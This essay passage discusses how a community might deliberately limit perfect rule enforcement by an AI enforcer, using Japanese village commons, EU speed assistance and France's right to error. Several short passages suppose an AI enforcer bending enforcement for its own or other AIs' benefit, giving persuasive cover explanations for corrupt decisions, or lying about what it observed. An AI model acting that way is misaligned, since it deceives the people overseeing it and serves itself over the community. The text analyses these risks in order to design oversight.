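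If a system can't enforce rules in people's homes, a future tyrant can't use it to enforce bad rules there, but it also can't protect present victims of domestic violence. Such a limit is easier to justify for surveillance of private conversations than for detection of poison in the water supply, where a single missed violation could kill thousands. A community would have to decide on limits separately for each kind of rule, much as the villagers of Yamanaka tolerated some illegal woodcutting while those of Shiwa guarded their dikes all night.

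An enforcer with the power to decide where to leave gaps might use it to benefit itself. Kolt gives the example of an AI agent that enforces cryptocurrency regulations less strictly so that it, or other AI agents, can trade more freely online. An AI that helps write the rules has a similar opportunity. The AI company Anthropic lists several of its Claude models among the contributors to the document that guides Claude's behaviour, which shows that an AI system can help write the rules that govern it. In this case the company invited the models to take part, so they weren't seizing control.

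A community that left gaps to protect itself from the enforcer would not want gaps in the rules that bind the enforcer and its controllers. It would also need someone other than the enforcer to enforce those rules. A second AI system built on the same model might share the first one's faults.

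## How could an enforcer leave room for rule-breaking on purpose?

Even if a community wants no gaps in the rules that bind its enforcer, it may want some in the rules that bind everyone else. It then has to decide at which stage the enforcer should hold back. If the enforcer detects violations and forgives them, a later controller could use the record, which wouldn't exist if the violations had gone undetected.

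### Where to leave the gap

The table lists seven options, starting with those that take effect earliest.

| Option | Stage | What it protects | Who pays | How people can abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override that the system logs and someone reviews | Prevention | Emergencies and open protest | People harmed by needless overrides | Drivers override out of habit, or officials use the log against critics |
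| Areas of life with no monitoring | Detection | Private conduct, including under future rulers | Victims of what happens there | Offenders move harmful conduct into those areas |
| Tolerance margin | Judgment | People who slip slightly over a limit | People exposed to the extra risk | Everyone moves up to the margin |
| Random non-enforcement | Penalty | People who break a rule once or twice | Victims whose offender wins the draw | The enforcer rigs the draw |
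| Detection followed only by a warning | Penalty | Honest errors and first protests | Victims of first offences | Members of a group take turns offending |
| Penalty chosen by the community | Penalty | Local knowledge and the chance to question a rule | Unpopular offenders | The majority spares its friends and ruins its enemies |
| Amnesty | After the violation, often years later | People who broke a rule the community now regrets | Victims, and people who obeyed at great cost | Leaders pardon allies, or people offend because they expect a pardon |

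Random non-enforcement hardly protects private conduct. If an enforcer ignored nine violations in ten at random, someone who broke a rule once would probably escape, but someone who broke it every week for a year would have only about a 0.4 per cent chance of avoiding any penalty (0.9 to the power of 52). A couple whose relationship was illegal would be breaking the law constantly, so the enforcer would penalise them sooner or later. An unmonitored home would protect them for as long as they kept the relationship there.

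People would also need to know that the draw was fair, because an enforcer that drew lots in private could spare its controllers' friends and call it luck. Hirano's villagers had a similar problem with winter fodder, which varied a lot in quality. McKean's chapter in the book by Bromley and colleagues describes how they cut the grass together, tied it into equal bundles and assigned them to households by lottery. Nobody knew in advance which bundles they would get, so everyone had a reason to make them equal. A community could likewise hold a public draw to choose which cases to ignore, using numbers instead of names.

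People can exploit warnings by taking turns, even if a warning counts towards a heavier penalty next time. If each of a household's five members gets one warning, the household can enter a closed forest five times before anyone is penalised. The Japanese villages shared out work and harvests by household rather than by individual, and a community could count warnings the same way, though one careless member could then use up the whole household's warning.

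An amnesty gives nothing to people who obeyed the old rule and suffered for it. It also encourages violations if people can guess when it is coming. A record that fades gradually avoids the second problem. In Johnson's rules for AI agents, an inactive agent's good and bad marks fade at the same rate. An agent with two good marks and eight bad ones has a score of 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. At the rate used in Johnson's simulation, about 70 rounds of inactivity would shrink the marks to one and four. The score would still be 0.2, so the agent can't recover just by waiting, but five new good marks would now raise it to 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6, compared with 7 ÷ 15 = 0.47 if the old marks had not faded. However, Johnson's system keeps the underlying list of sanctions permanently, so a later controller could still use it.

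### Making officials explain their leniency

Custers proposes a "comply-or-explain" rule for officials who decide not to enforce the law. Companies in many countries already follow a similar rule, which requires them to either obey a code of good management or say publicly why they haven't. Enforcement officers would apply the law by default and explain any decision to let someone off. Technology could record each exception so that officers treat similar cases more consistently.

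An officer who lets a man off for speeding because his wife is in labour would record the reason, the speed and the route. If another officer fined a driver in the same position, that driver could cite the first decision. The records could also help legislators. If officers declined to enforce a speed limit 400 times in a year and gave the same reason 300 times, the council would have good evidence that the limit needed an exception. Custers adds that enforcement software that learns from data could use such cases to recognise a hospital trip or an ambulance automatically.

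The rule makes it more work to be lenient than to issue a fine. If a fine takes one minute to issue and an explanation for leniency takes ten to write, a busy officer will tend to fine. The community could reduce this bias by also asking officers to explain a random sample of their fines. Officers might still avoid the paperwork by pretending not to have seen a violation. Human supervisors would find this hard to discover, but an enforcer that had detected the violation itself would find it easy.

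Comply-or-explain would be less useful if the enforcer were the official. A superintelligence could probably write a persuasive explanation for any decision, including a corrupt one, so the explanation would be poor evidence of why it had acted. People outside the system would need to compare its decisions across many cases and have the authority to reverse them. These reviewers could be corrupt too, but they could rotate, as the patrols did in Nagaike. The men who patrolled the commons there worked in teams, and all the eligible men took a turn, so everyone who used the power to punish was later subject to it.

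A community would also have to control who else saw the records. Custers notes that when authorities fail to act on violations revealed by technology, online platforms may block users themselves or redesign the service. An official pardon would do little good if an employer or landlord could read about the offence and impose a private penalty.

### Two schemes already in use

New cars in the European Union have a speed-control system, called intelligent speed assistance, that drivers can override. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires the system to be able to alert drivers when they exceed the local limit, through the accelerator or some other form of feedback, and to let them switch it off. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, explains in *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* that the system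 stays off only for the current journey. In the versions the group considers most effective, the car cuts engine power at the limit, and the driver can override this by pressing the pedal harder.

These terms apply to ordinary new cars, not just to a trial. In March, ETSC (2026) listed speed assistance among the features passenger cars need to be approved for sale in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026), a further stage of the same safety law began on 7 July 2026, adding requirements such as emergency braking that detects pedestrians and cyclists. The Commission has also committed to evaluating the law in 2027, which ETSC (2026) welcomed in June.

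A speed limiter that drivers can override lets them exceed the limit in an emergency, such as a drive to hospital, without asking anyone's permission. Drivers can also use the override for no good reason, which puts pedestrians at risk. The override does not excuse speeding, so a camera or a police officer can still catch the driver, and the ordinary legal process decides the penalty.

Regulators have collected some information about how drivers use the system. Under the detailed rules on EUR-Lex (2023), the EU's legal database, the authorities that approve new cars had to send combined figures to the Commission on 7 July 2024 and at least every six months for the next two years. The figures included the average time before drivers switched the system off. Averages like these can show that people find the system irritating without exposing any particular driver, but they can't show whether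 someone switched it off because of an emergency or the beeping. A community that wanted to learn from each override would have to record who used it and why, and that record would be much more dangerous if someone misused it.

France has tried leniency at the penalty stage, through an August 2018 law that created a "right to error" in people's dealings with public authorities. If someone breaks a rule for the first time, or makes a factual mistake in a declaration, the authority may not fine them or withhold a benefit as a punishment, provided they correct the problem on their own initiative or by a deadline after the authority asks them to. A baker who leaves some income off a form, for example, could submit a corrected one and avoid the penalty, but would still owe any tax due.

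The right does not cover fraud or bad faith, which the law defines as breaking a rule deliberately. If the person disputes the accusation, the authority has to prove it. The law also excludes several kinds of penalty, including those required by EU law and those for breaking rules that directly protect public health, safety or the environment.

The French scheme fits honest error well, and it would work even if officials missed nothing. An enforcer that detected every mistake could send every correction notice the same day. But the scheme doesn't protect protesters, since they break the rule on purpose. It also depends heavily on distinguishing mistakes from bad faith, which a superintelligent enforcer might be able to do but people would find hard to check.

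### Four enforcers for Hirano

Thirty villagers of Hirano deliberately entered the closed commons to cut poles for their vegetables. They thought the headman had set opening day too late. If they were right, and a superintelligent enforcer had been guarding the land instead of young men on horseback, neither scheme would have suited their case perfectly.

If the enforcer locked the commons, nobody could cut the poles. The crop would fail unless the headman changed the date in time or the villagers found poles elsewhere. They could petition him, but thirty signatures would show less desperation than thirty people risking a penalty. If he ignored them, he would see his mistake when the vegetables died, too late to help that year. Nobody would break the rule, but villagers might come to see it as something that the headman and his machine imposed on them.

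If the enforcer instead fined everyone the same amount, only households whose crops were worth more than the fine would enter. With a fine of 100, a household with vegetables worth 150 would enter, and one with vegetables worth 60 would stay out and lose them. The villages normally confiscated whatever an intruder had cut. If the enforcer did the same, even households that paid the fine would lose their poles, so entering would save nobody's crop.

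A fixed fine could also hide the headman's mistake. The original detectives took the case to the village leaders because the intruders outnumbered and outranked them. A superintelligent enforcer would have no such difficulty and could immediately fine all thirty and close the case, so the leaders might never have to discuss why so many respectable people had broken the rule. Some villagers might then treat the fine as the price of early entry, as parents did in Haifa.

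First-offence warnings would save the crops as long as the villagers kept their poles. They would also spare people who couldn't afford a fine. But anyone who had already used up a warning by cutting grass too early would be penalised for joining the protest, while their neighbours paid nothing. Warnings could also allow too much cutting. If 100 households each used their warning to cut ten poles in the same season, they would take 1,000 from land that could spare only 600, even though none had offended twice. Thirty warnings in one morning would clearly show that something was wrong, but only if the enforcer reported them together instead of just messaging each person privately.

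In the fourth design, the enforcer reports the entry and leaves the penalty to the village. The villagers could explain why they needed the poles, and the enforcer could supply facts that the original detectives lacked, such as how soon the vegetables would need support and whether early cutting would harm the plants. The assembly could change the date and let the villagers keep the poles, but still ask them for a donation to the school. Everyone would see that the rule still applied and that the headman could be wrong.

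This is the best of the four for Hirano, though it relies on the village being fair. The intruders included heads of leading households, and the village might not have penalized thirty poor families so tactfully. The headman would have to stand aside while the assembly discussed his mistake. A village that disliked the intruders could ostracize them, and McKean says ostracism could go far enough to threaten life. The enforcer could guard against this by refusing to carry out penalties above a maximum the community had set in advance.

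If the villagers were wrong about the date, the lock would look better, because it would have protected the plants from a premature harvest. The other designs are reasonable only because the commons could survive one such harvest and the village could learn from it.

### The publicity problem

A community would have to decide how much to tell people about whichever design it chose. If it announced that the enforcer ignored the first 10 km/h over the speed limit, drivers would use the whole margin. If it kept the margin secret, the enforcer would have to mislead people about the rule it was applying.

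Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, examined this problem in criminal law. He built on the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's observation that a law forbidding people to steal differs from a law ordering judges to punish thieves. Dan-Cohen calls rules addressed to the public "conduct rules" and rules addressed to officials "decision rules". One doesn't automatically follow from the other, though people often assume it does, because an official can have good reasons to excuse conduct that the public still shouldn't engage in.

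He imagines the public and the officials in two soundproof rooms. Someone might commit a crime under duress, because another person has threatened them. Lawmakers may want people to resist threats, and worry that a known excuse would weaken their resolve. They may also think it unfair to punish someone for giving in to pressure that the judge might not have resisted either. With soundproof rooms, lawmakers could serve both aims by telling the public only that the crime is forbidden and telling judges to excuse people who acted under duress.

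In real life people hear both messages, so the excuse may weaken the prohibition. But the rooms can be partly separated. For example, Dan-Cohen mentions the practice of not telling juries that they can acquit people who break unjust laws. Legal Theory Lexicon (2003) describes another method, in which judges say plainly that ignorance of the law is no excuse, then excuse ignorant defendants in technical language that few non-lawyers understand.

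Dan-Cohen argues that sending different messages to the two groups is compatible with the rule of law, but says it leaves difficult moral questions open. He adds that people seldom complain when a court treats them more gently than they expected. That is true of defendants, but secret leniency can still hurt people who take the public rule seriously. A shop worker who believes that the law never excuses duress might refuse a robber's order to open the safe, and get shot. If a speed limit has a secret margin, cautious drivers keep to 50 while better-informed drivers do 60.

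A superintelligent enforcer would find it especially hard to keep its leniency secret. Dan-Cohen notes that even in his imaginary world, people might guess the decision rules from the pattern of outcomes. Under human policing, a driver who speeds without getting a ticket may have been lucky. If everyone knows that the enforcer sees every car, luck can't explain a missing ticket, and a few drivers comparing their tickets could work out how much speeding it allows within days. To prevent this, the enforcer would have to lie about what it saw or vary its decisions so that nobody could recognise a pattern. A community that needs to know whether its enforcer is honest has a strong reason not to train it to do either.

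Openness about leniency causes less trouble if the leniency depends on something people can't easily arrange. Every driver can use an announced margin of 10 km/h over the speed limit, but few can truthfully say that their wife is in labour. An enforcer that could check such claims at little expense could publish its list of excuses and penalise people who lied. Suppose a false claim would save a driver a $200 fine, and anyone caught lying had to pay the fine plus a penalty. If the enforcer exposed 95 per cent of false claims, a penalty of $11 would deter a driver who was indifferent to risk, because lying would cost slightly more than $200 on average. Human officials who exposed only 10 per cent would need a penalty of more than $1,800.

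The Japanese villages experienced both outcomes. Some households exploited the young detectives' weaknesses by sending attractive daughters to cut grass illegally. But when nearly everyone in Yamanaka stole wood during the depression and the witnesses stayed silent, villagers did not become more casual about the rules, even after they saw that the commons had survived. Everyone knew about the leniency but also understood that it was for desperate people in a desperate year. A large city could not count on that shared understanding, so it would need clearer conditions for leniency.

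### Rules that should have no gap

Custers thinks society should identify which rules require unconditional compliance and which should not be perfectly enforced. One reason to require unconditional compliance with a rule is that breaking it does irreversible harm. A ban on poisoning a reservoir is an example, because anything the community learned from a violation would come too late to save the people who drank the water. A rule against harvesting early could be enforced less strictly, since the community can learn from a violation and let the plants grow back.

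Strict enforcement can also cause irreversible harm. A car that cannot exceed the speed limit may prevent a fatal crash, but it may also stop a dying passenger from reaching hospital in time. The community has to compare the harm that strict enforcement could prevent with the harm it could cause. The comparison is easy for the reservoir, since hardly anyone could have a good reason to poison it.

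Another reason to leave no gap is that a violation can harm a particular person who never agreed to take the risk. When someone cuts too much grass on the commons, all the villagers share the loss and can decide together to forgive it. But if they forgive the theft of a fisher's catch, they are giving away the fisher's property. The village could pay for the stolen fish out of common funds, so that the people who wanted the gap would bear its cost, but no payment would make it acceptable to leave someone exposed to a preventable assault.

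The test of identifiable victims would miss some serious harms. Air pollution may shorten thousands of lives even though nobody can say which factory harmed which person. People can also claim to be victims of conduct that merely offends them, as believers might with blasphemy. An identifiable victim is therefore useful mainly as a reason to close a gap in enforcement, and the lack of one is not enough to justify leaving the gap open.

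The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a more general case for near-perfect prevention. His vulnerable world hypothesis, published in 2019, is that if technology keeps advancing, it will probably eventually give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless societies become much better at preventing dangerous acts and cooperating globally. In one of his examples, anyone could make a nuclear weapon from easily available materials. Even if almost everyone were peaceful, a few people would want to use one.

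Suppose 10 million people could build such a weapon and one in a million of them tried each year, making ten attempts a year. An enforcer that stopped 99 per cent of them would still let through one attack every ten years on average. To reduce this to one every 10,000 years, it would have to stop 99.999 per cent. An irrigation community could do well even if its guards missed three thefts in four, but no civilisation could survive if its enforcer missed the same share of these attacks.

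Bostrom's argument depends on whether such a technology will exist, which nobody knows. His hypothetical remedy would keep everyone under constant surveillance through a device they wear, and he acknowledges that a despotic government could misuse such a system. If the weapon required a rare material or a large machine, the enforcer could provide the same protection by locking those away, without watching anyone's home. Full enforcement would require watching nearly everyone only if the ingredients were ordinary, and that surveillance would replace the risk from the weapon with another catastrophic risk.

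The enforcer shouldn't decide which rules belong in this group, because each addition would increase its own power. A simple majority might add rules that serve only itself, for instance by declaring that a minority's religion does irreversible harm. A safer procedure would require a large majority, including support from the people the rule would restrict most, and would remove each rule after a fixed period unless the community renewed it. This would slow the response to a new danger, so the community might allow a ban of a few months while it debated.

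The enforcer should also consider whether changing the rule would work better than enforcing it more strictly. When Nagaike's growing number of horses led villagers to compete for winter fodder in 1923, the village began dividing the harvest equally, rather than increasing patrols. Households could no longer keep whatever they cut, so nobody gained by cutting faster. A community can also reduce the incentive for some dangerous conduct, by replacing a toxic chemical with a safe one or paying people to hand in their weapons. Fewer people would then want to break the rule, and the enforcer would need less power to stop those who did.
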